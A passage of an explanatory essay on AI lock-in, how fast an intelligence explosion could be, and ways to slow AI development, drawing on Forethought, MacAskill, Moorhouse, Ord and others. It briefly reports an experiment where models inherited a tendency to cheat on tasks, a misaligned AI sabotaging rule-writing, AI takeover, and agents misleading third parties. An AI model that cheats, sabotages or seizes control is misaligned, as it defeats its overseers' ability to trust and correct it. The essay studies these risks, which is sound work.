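The institution must then act on the record. MacAskill describes a dominant government that aligns an AGI with its constitution and gives it authority over all military and police AI. Because the values of these systems might shift as they learn from experience, the government could restart the original AGI from storage and have it check the systems, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that several copies with slightly different experiences could vote on difficult questions. A very cautious institution could also forbid any reasoning that might change its values, including most philosophy.

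Finally, the institution must survive its enemies. If it starts with unchallenged economic and military power, it can build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else. It can also prevent rivals from making dangerous weapons or escaping into space. Its builders could do little about aliens or the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident about storage and about a dominant institution's ability to defend itself. They are less sure that the AI would have the intended values and keep them, and most of the argument depends on this. Majority voting corrects random errors but not a flaw that every copy shares. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, in a paper for Forethought, list such correlated failures among the drawbacks of their proposal to put an identical AI enforcer on every spacecraft leaving the solar system. But if alignment remains unsolved, the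 likely result is an AI takeover, which wouldn't keep the future open either.

The argument also assumes that an institution can keep reasoning without changing its values. If careful moral reasoning leads everyone to similar conclusions, an institution could keep different values only by refusing to reason. The argument is also only about what is feasible, and Finnveden and his co-authors allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its founders could not later change.

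They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside aliens, and say this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. They are much more confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because one willing to stop all progress could do so. The case for lock-in was less developed before their report. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of the blog's argument that this century is important, and describes the blog's main treatment of the subject as "pretty hand-wavy".

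### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent in stages. In MacAskill's example, leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before the technology for permanent control exists. The leaders could also begin by protecting their own positions and decide later which laws to make permanent.

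Longer terms alone are not enough to keep a regime in power forever. If its leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each term, their chance of lasting ten terms is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the terms add up. If they halve the risk after each term, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, their chance of lasting forever is about 81%. A regime achieves escape velocity only if it becomes safer faster than new dangers appear, and the mechanisms in the table are reasons to think it could.

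MacAskill even thinks the founders of the United States might turn out to have achieved this. Their constitution has preserved recognisable versions of some of their values for over 250 years, and the country could build AI-enforced institutions based on those values. But the founders could not have foreseen AI, so this would be more an example of lasting influence than of prediction.

Overall, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be wonderful or worthless, an event that made either outcome about 79% likely would reduce the variance by a third.

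Some steps in the reasoning behind this estimate have numerical probabilities. When he wrote the essay, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. He describes the remaining steps only in words, calling it "reasonably likely", for instance, that one power will come to dominate the world. The step with the most historical support is that people will try to entrench themselves. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

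### Inertia in AI behaviour rules

Choices can also last because changing them is inconvenient. AI developers publish model specs, which describe how their systems should behave. OpenAI says it writes its spec with up to the next three months in mind, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to its own. In Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), James Tillman argues that these provisional rules could end up governing far more capable systems.

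1. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, which can pass on the older models' habits. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways of cheating on its tasks and kept only its reasoning from cases where it had not cheated. A second model trained on that reasoning still picked up the tendency to cheat.
2. Revising a spec takes work inside the company. Lawyers, engineers and executives have to agree again, and staff may need to rebuild their training methods. The existing rules have also been through billions of conversations, so their faults are better known than those of any replacement.
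3. Users and software developers get used to how a model behaves. OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o because people were attached to its manner. A company whose product relies on a model refusing harmful requests would need new filters if the model stopped refusing.
4. Public expectations make some changes costly. If everyone knows that AI systems are impartial about politicians, a government that demands a partial one will be seen to be grabbing power.

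Each of these reasons to expect early choices to last has limits. Developers can train against a specific habit once they notice it, though broad attitudes may be harder to change. Users can't be attached to uses of AI that don't exist yet. Public expectations probably protect good rules better than bad ones. Developers have also already changed some early choices. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* reports that the company has revised the Spec substantially since the first version in 2024.

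Tillman's argument is more worrying if there is an intelligence explosion. He imagines a model whose intelligence doubles every week for two or three months, while exhausted supervisors make one urgent decision after another. Keeping the previous model's rules would look cautious, or might not feel like a choice at all. The supervisors could ask AI to write better rules, but that would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity for sabotage.

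He suggests that companies prepare alternative specs, along with training data and tests for them, and try them internally on smaller models. He also suggests they look for what he calls "wet cement" moments, when a new use of AI has no settled rules and the first ones may last. How an AI agent should treat people other than its user is a current example. It could bargain hard with them, mislead them or give in to their threats, and models still behave inconsistently in these situations.

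### Laws that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that every major new law and institution include a reauthorisation clause, so that it lapses after a set period unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson wanted this for all laws. He wrote to Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. The idea has worked in diplomacy, where interim agreements helped bring countries into the satellite network Intelsat.

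Twenty years could be far too long during an intelligence explosion, so MacAskill suggests that a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computation. If the limit were 20 years' worth at the present rate, and the rate doubled every year, the law would expire in a little under four years. A weakness of this method is that anyone with enough computers could bring the date forward.

Expiry dates in ordinary laws often don't work as intended. According to JOLT Digest, from Harvard's technology law journal, legislators may promise a faithful review to win over opponents, but the review may then leave out critical information, and the temporary law becomes permanent. Letting a law expire can also be more dangerous than keeping it. If a ban on claiming other star systems lapses for a single year, the claims made in that year could last forever. A law with an expiry date keeps options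 open only if nothing irreversible can happen after it ends.

### Agreements that can't wait

Some good agreements are possible only before people know the outcome, just as a house can be insured only before it burns down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to the United States and China. Suppose each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that each country's utility rises with the logarithm of its resources, as in Drexler's model. Each country would then value the gamble as much as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, while an agreement to share equally would give each 5,000.

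More generally, a country with probability *p* of winning values the gamble at 10,000ᵖ units. Both it and its rival prefer the equal split when *p* is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the stronger side would demand a larger share. Once it is clear who will win, the winner has no selfish reason to share at all, so waiting for more knowledge, which is usually wise, would destroy this agreement.

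Individuals could make similar deals. Someone who cares a lot about owning resources in space could insure a more cautious person against the risk that private ownership never happens or leaves them behind. Two people could even agree that if moral realism turns out to be true, as judged by an AI system they both trust, the one who would be less motivated by moral truth pays the other.

Expiry dates are risky for the deal between the great powers. If both sides knew that it would end in 20 years, they might race to be stronger at the next negotiation, and the agreement could collapse early. Forethought also gives an example in favor of a limited term. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, and this provision arguably made the treaty possible, because nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth.

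Enforcement is harder still, since no higher power could punish a country about to win everything. The two sides could grow at the same rate and retaliate against small violations, but one of them might secretly build a decisive weapon. They could give AI systems the power to enforce the deal, or jointly build an impartial AI-controlled military. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* goes further and proposes that they build a single "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good". That would solve the enforcement problem, but both governments would have to trust the AI's ethical judgments, and philosophers don't yet agree on how to check them.

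People may also sign deals they don't understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold theirs for very little, and a few insiders became very rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can stake, perhaps to 10%, and creating ways to cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when made.

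Deals could also settle who owns resources without settling how to use them. This would partly reconcile the arguments for early agreements with those for temporary ones, since a country that is sure of its share can take its time deciding how to use it. But it would still give today's governments a lasting claim to those resources, which their citizens might later regret.

A treaty could instead try to stop the race altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft that would prohibit superintelligence. The draft would also recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if sanctions and other measures failed. Such a treaty would bind countries early so that the larger decisions could be made later.

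### Knowing which effects are good

If some of today's choices have permanent effects, some mistakes will be permanent too. MacAskill expects many of his own proposals to be misguided or even harmful. For example, faster AI development in democracies might prevent an autocracy from dominating the world, but it could also intensify an arms race. Tillman has similar doubts about corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Many people would want every future system to be corrigible, but absolute corrigibility could be disastrous if the people responsible for a system were planning a coup.

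MacAskill's point about AI takeover is that anyone who thinks human civilisation would be better than an AI one accepts that some possible futures can be compared. It is also fairly easy to see that preventing a permanent dictatorship is probably good, since dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic. It is much harder to say whether a particular voting rule for AI systems would improve the next million years. The argument for lasting influence therefore supports preventing clearly bad outcomes and postponing irreversible choices more strongly than it supports any detailed plan.

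Even a good and lasting change may be out of reach if the outcome is already settled. Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato examine this in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026). They compare two campaigns for a local bill that both seem to have an even chance of success. In one, the councillors are undecided. In the other, they will follow the mayor, who has already decided, though the campaigners don't know which way. Lobbying the councillors is much more useful in the first case.

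In their model, a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whatever the starting odds. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 1% chance only to about 2%. For small efforts, the gain is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance of success. If people are unsure of *p*, the expected gain is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of *p*, where *m* is their average estimate.

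Suppose someone gives civilisation a 10% chance of a mostly-great future. If they are certain of that figure, the expected gain is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If they instead think there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 91%, the average is still 10%, but the expected gain is proportional to only 0.017, so the same work would do less than a fifth as much good.

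Moorhouse and Attubato think the true chance is most likely close to zero, with a smaller possibility that it is close to one. Their best guess is that this uncertainty reduces the expected benefit of work on flourishing by about 60%. It reduces the expected benefit of work on survival by less, because people know more about humanity's chances of surviving. Nuclear near misses suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, and it is easy to imagine how humanity could get through. Accounting for the uncertainty therefore makes work on survival look about twice as promising relative to work on flourishing.

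That is a small change compared with MacAskill and Trammell's guesses, which favoured flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and would still favour it by 5 to 500 if halved. But the comparison assumes that people have equal control over the odds of both. If nobody can tell which actions improve the distant future, people have much less control over the odds of flourishing. Moorhouse and Attubato are wary of drawing large conclusions from such abstract categories and would give most weight to how promising each concrete proposal is.

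## How fast could the transition be, and can it be slowed?

Anyone's influence over these decisions depends partly on how quickly they arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of technological progress in a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In their timeline, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum.

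Even if technological change sped up, people would not think or negotiate any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest another comparison, in which all of the last century's technological change still happened but everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

### Growth in research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure "AI research effort" by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same thinking. In early 2025, the computing power available for running trained models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. For example, the price of matching GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in under three years. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI researchers by about 25 (2.5 × 10) each year.

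Running costs fall largely because training improves. The computation used to train leading models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds a year. The estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching models to use tools, which might add another factor of three. It also leaves out the option of running smarter AI researchers instead of more of them.

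Human research effort grows about 4% a year. AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year, or 2,400%, which is about 600 times the human rate. This growth adds little to the total while AI does only a small share of the work. But if AI systems did as much research as 100,000 people and their effort kept growing 25-fold a year, they would match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months.

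The argument doesn't require this growth to continue at full speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two scenarios for the decade after AI research effort matches human effort. In the conservative one, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing.

| Growth per year | Early 2025 | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | none | 2x |
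| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Compute for running models | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | 5x | 25x |
| Human research effort | 1.04x | 1.04x | 1.04x |

### From research effort to technology

More researchers don't produce proportionally more technology, for two reasons. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which economists call "fishing out". People working at the same time also duplicate each other's work, which they call "stepping on toes". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation, from the economist Charles Jones:

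dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is research effort and δ is the productivity of each researcher. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and a lower λ means that researchers duplicate more of each other's work. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Using a model of this type, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In the conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold every year, which multiplies it by 5¹⁰, or about ten million, over the decade. (One passage in their paper gives ten billion, which doesn't match their table.) They estimate this growth would produce over three hundred years' worth of progress.

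A simplified calculation gives similar results and shows how much depends on λ. Suppose effort has long grown at a rate *n* of about 4% a year, and then starts growing at a faster rate *m*. After *t* years, A^β has increased by a factor of 1 + (n/m)(e^(λmt) − 1). A century at the old rate would have increased it by a factor of e^(100λn). Setting the two factors equal at *t* = 10 gives the *m* needed to fit a century of progress into ten years. The value of β cancels out because the present rate of progress already reflects how hard ideas are to find.

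| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effort needed for a century in a decade | about 850-fold | about 25,000-fold |
| Progress in a decade if effort grows fivefold a year | about 315 years | about 220 years |

Duplication of work among researchers makes the requirement about 30 times larger, but ten million is still far more than enough. The conservative scenario is less cautious about algorithms, since it assumes that they keep improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade while training runs stay the same size. If algorithms stopped improving too, growth in the compute for running models would increase research effort only about 1,000-fold. That would be just enough with λ = 1 but far too little with λ = 0.5.

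### Software, technology and industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse call this acceleration across science and engineering a technology explosion. It could happen without a software explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms and the improved systems then make further improvements even faster, all on the same chips. For a software explosion to keep going, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance. If one generation of AI systems makes the next twice as good at research, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress soon levels off.

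In several kinds of software, doubling research effort seems to have usually more than doubled performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think there is a roughly even chance of a self-sustaining software loop. They also think there is a lot of room for improvement, since by one rough measure language models need 100,000 times as much computation as people to learn.

An industrial explosion would follow once robots could do nearly all skilled manual work. Factories could then make the robots, chips and power plants for more factories without being limited by a shortage of human labour. Based on how quickly manufacturers build factories and robots today, MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even months. Energy wouldn't be an early limit. Humanity's energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and solar panels covering less than 2% of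 the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times what humanity uses now. Growth would start more slowly because people would have to build the first good robots, but more factories would eventually mean more chips and so more AI.

### When growth runs to a vertical asymptote

Ord shows that Jones's equation allows a software explosion even though ideas get harder to find. *A* now stands for the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research, research effort is the available compute multiplied by *A*. With compute fixed, progress is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

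Suppose the exponent is 1.5 and efficiency is initially growing at 100% a year. The first doubling takes about seven months, the second takes five, and each one after that takes about 70% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months, so the growth curve has a vertical asymptote at that point. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real systems to reach infinity. The model would stop applying before then, though possibly only after an enormous increase in efficiency.

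Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. If progress is proportional to *A* log *A*, for example, the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. Economists usually model progress as proportional to *A* raised to some power, which rules out this kind of growth.

A real asymptote also requires the time between one generation of AI and the next to approach zero. Suppose each system takes three months to build its successor, and each successor's capability is the square of the last. Starting from 2, capability reaches 65,536 after one year and about 10⁷⁷ after two, but it never becomes infinite. Suppose instead that each generation adds only one unit, but the first takes six months, the next three, the next one and a half, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then fit into a year, and capability would grow without limit as the end of that year approached.

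This makes an asymptote less likely, since training and testing take time, but it doesn't rule out changes far too fast for governments to follow. It also suggests that setting a minimum time between generations would limit the speed more than restricting how much each generation may improve. Ord lists several restrictions that companies or governments could consider, including limits on how much capability may increase per month and compulsory pauses at certain levels.

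### Experiments, compute and data

Physical experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. Thinking can't replace a drug trial, some experiments take a fixed amount of time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in particle physics. They add that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the best experiments. To allow for physical limits, they raise their estimate of the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of what the conservative scenario provides.

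That allowance is a guess, and averaging makes less sense when a technology depends on progress in several fields. For example, better theory doesn't help patients until someone has tested the resulting drug. A decade with a century's worth of progress in mathematics but only ten years' worth in medicine would also bring different problems from those in the paper's comparison with 1925.

Compute could limit AI research, because researchers often have to train models to test their ideas. Training new systems also takes months. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined both limits for Forethought in 2025 and found possible ways around them. In a 2026 paper for the same group, Davidson concluded that running out of useful training data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not prevent it from accelerating.

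*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates training compute to a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Within two families of models, the logarithm of time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If this continues, slower growth in compute will slow the growth of time horizons, unless better algorithms make up for it.

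### What had changed by late 2026

The same paper estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold improvement MacAskill and Moorhouse used. Time horizons have also continued to grow quickly, doubling about every seven months for machine learning tasks in 2025. Fist, Khan and colleagues give the same doubling time for software development in 2026, and five months for cybersecurity, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

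AI now does a significant share of AI research, at least at one company. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested agreeing in advance on a trigger that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half of machine learning researchers' work. The two measures aren't the same, but such a large rise in six months suggests that governments have little time to define a trigger.

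METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied Anthropic's progress from the inside. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR found that progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check the report because it relies on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability.

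Other evidence points to a slower transition. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, accept their first attempt and miss the most important findings. These are serious weaknesses in research that involves choosing what to study next.

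Noahpinion also describes arguments by the writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. Naam says that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Garicano and Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but conclude that each advance requires more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their results make a software explosion less likely, but have less effect on the case for a century of progress in a decade, because the conservative scenario already assumes no such explosion.

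Forecasts of the transition's speed differ. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics AI has suddenly become so good at, because both reward enormous persistence in trying neglected ideas. But a computer can often check a proof cheaply, while testing an idea about AI may require an expensive training run.

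In a debate that Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Even that date fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, since they expected AI research effort to match human effort by 2045, but the disagreement over timing matters more for anyone deciding what to do next year.

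### Ways to slow down

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely only if developers keep scaling AI and don't agree to slow down. They suggest several ways to slow down.

A country with a large lead could give up part of it to be more cautious, as in MacAskill's proposal for a one-month pause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and replies that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. People worry about Chinese strengths that have little to do with advanced AI, and no result on a capability test would reassure them. A country that plans to get further ahead before slowing down may therefore never slow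 down.

Rivals could also agree to slow down together. Their position resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing in any one round, but both do better if neither races than if both do. Suppose the payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 5 | 1 |

If there is only one round, each country does better by racing. If there may be more, each can promise to slow until the other races, and then to race in every later round. If *d* is the chance that another round follows, slowing throughout is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to each country, and breaking the agreement is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Neither country gains by breaking the agreement if *d* is at least 50%.

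An agreement to slow down is easier to keep before any country is close to permanent dominance. A country that expects to gain such dominance by racing in secret need not fear retaliation, and the same problem applies to a deal to share resources. Inspectors would also have to discover violations quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a different incentive, which is that a guaranteed share is more appealing than a gamble on taking everything.

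Regulation could slow AI as a side effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention compulsory tests for alignment and dangerous capabilities before deployment, and welfare rights for AI systems with a reasonable claim to moral status. They expect such rules to need international agreement, since they would otherwise favour countries without them. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a test required only before public release would do little to stop a model from building its successor. If companies had to spend two months testing each model before using it for AI research, they could go through at most six generations a year.

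The most surprising suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. Suppose software can improve about 1,000-fold, or ten doublings, before reaching its limits. If human researchers make five of those doublings before AI takes over their work, only a 32-fold improvement remains for the fast phase. An earlier start would also give society useful AI advice sooner. But people would have to accept dangerous systems earlier, and by late 2026 much of the opportunity had passed because AI was already speeding up its own development.

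### Can the United States afford it?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack assumes that slower progress would be safer and asks what the United States would lose in its competition with China by slowing down. "Pacing" means running research on the most advanced AI below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. Parrack concludes that the country could probably do this without losing its main advantage, which is having about nine times China's AI compute rather than models that are a few months ahead.

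A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra researchers and experiments get in each other's way, much as they would with λ = 0.5 in Jones's equation. The company could therefore move about 70% of its research compute to safety and security before its speed fell to its rival's.

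The United States' advantage over China is larger in deployment, since nine times the compute can run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its compute into research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China. It could use that compute to run AI systems that work in the economy or defend against attacks.

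Parrack adds that racing may not be faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have cost OpenAI weeks or months. A slower pace would also give companies time to improve their security. Without better security, China could steal a model and erase the American lead overnight. The plan is most likely to fail if two things go wrong together, for example if companies slow down while export controls on chips collapse. China might also pool its compute while American companies keep competing with each other.

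Other estimates of the compute ratio are higher. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 to 1. At the company level, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined.

Chinese AI companies also depend on American progress. They train on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, and copy methods that others have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. Limiting American research compute would probably shrink the American lead without eliminating it. Holding back finished models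 for longer might preserve or even widen the lead, but it would not slow research inside the companies.

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, sees the same gap as a reason not to slow down. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". The compute figures are good evidence against the claim that any slowdown would hand the lead to China. But a long slowdown would be riskier, because China could use the time to make more chips of its own.

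### Should delay come before other plans?

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Many signatories wanted something milder than a pause. One of them, Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

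Others want to slow down immediately. Christiano would probably do so until security, governance and risk management are good enough that people could stop AI development later if they had to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it arrives that soon. On this view, people should gain time before trying to design a good post-AGI society, because designing one will take years they don't have.

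MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some preparations can't wait, because governments need years to negotiate treaties and build institutions. Much of this work also requires few resources, so little is lost if an intelligence explosion never comes. A pause needs planning too, because someone has to decide what would justify ending it, and a country that is behind in AI may refuse to join unless it knows what happens afterwards.

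Fist and his colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest preparing for a slowdown without committing to one. Governments would define when automated research becomes severely dangerous, and companies that crossed that threshold would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and his colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation. But they want governments to start developing ways to check compliance now, because countries that distrust each other can't make an agreement without a way to verify it.

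A campaign for delay and research on treaties can go ahead together, since researchers would have to design any treaty to slow AI. The case for putting delay first is stronger for detailed or permanent arrangements, because without a delay people would settle them in a hurry. If Mowshowitz's forecast is roughly right, rules that could take effect within a year deserve more attention than rules for distant space.

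Anyone who wants to control the pace of the transition faces a measurement problem. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement with China. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* objects to the plan's forecast that, even with the delay, the economy would grow by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037.

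### Where governments stand

The US government has rejected calls for strong rules. According to ChinaTalk, Trump dismissed the concerns behind Amodei's call to slow down as a conspiracy. In November 2026, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Unless this position changes, any American slowdown would have to come mainly from the companies, which would each fear losing ground to the others.

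China's economic planning agency said the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. Such standards could slow individual products, but they don't commit China to limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, and China has no agreement with the United States to do so.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact" and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks could slow AI development if companies had to pass them before using one model to build the next, though none of the four areas limits its speed in itself. Burnham plans to seek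 support for the compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

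## Can the other problems be left to aligned AI?

If an intelligence explosion could begin within a few years, people may reasonably ask why they should work on anything except alignment before then. On the "all or nothing" view, a treaty written now would be useless if AI took over and unnecessary if it didn't, because an aligned superintelligence could write a better one. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument.

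They give drug discovery as an example. If AI will soon find promising drugs far faster than chemists can, a chemist who searches by hand today helps only the patients who need a drug before AI finds it. Research on institutions could be similar. Suppose 50 people spend five years studying how to govern space, which is 250 person-years of work. AI systems that did as much research as 10,000 people could repeat it in about nine days. If nobody needed the answer sooner, the early work would have saved nine days, and the 50 people could have worked on alignment instead.

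But someone may need the answer before these AI systems exist. The obstacle may also be something other than a lack of research, such as a government that refuses to negotiate.

### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some problems to arrive before AI that can solve them. AI might disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to protect that debate. A small group might also seize a country using AI well short of superintelligence. The group would then control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger of such a power grab comes earlier than the danger of AI takeover, because AI systems can take over more easily if powerful people are willing to help them.

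Other opportunities close early because countries are already setting precedents. Norms on autonomous weapons could affect how many armed drones countries build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant agreement had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the schedules on which institutions change their leaders. Politicians usually serve for years, and a company can take months or years to replace its chief executive. The people already in charge when superintelligence arrives may therefore make the most important decisions, and they will use its help for their own purposes. They will also rely on what they already know. A minister who first hears about digital minds during an intelligence explosion may not learn fast enough to judge the AI's advice.

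Terms of office are a stronger reason to act early than precedents, because voters can't easily replace a president mid-term, while a government can break a weapons treaty if AI makes the weapons valuable enough.

Sometimes the best way to prepare for a problem is to postpone it until AI can help. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, which would leave time to ask superintelligent advisers how to govern other stars. Countries could make this agreement without knowing the right answer, but they would have to make it before the first launch.

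### Agreements before anyone knows who will win

Rawls used the phrase "veil of ignorance" for choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to the period before anyone knows who will have power after an intelligence explosion. An example of a deal made in that period would be an equal split between the United States and China, agreed before either wins the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also have the winner respect the loser's sovereignty.

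Such a deal can also suit unequal rivals. Suppose the weaker country has a 20% chance of winning everything and the stronger has an 80% chance, and each values resources at the square root of its share, so four times as much is worth only twice as much. They can race, or they can agree to divide everything 20–80.

| | Value of racing or keeping everything | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker country, before the race | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
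| Stronger country, before the race | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| Stronger country, after winning | 1.00 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

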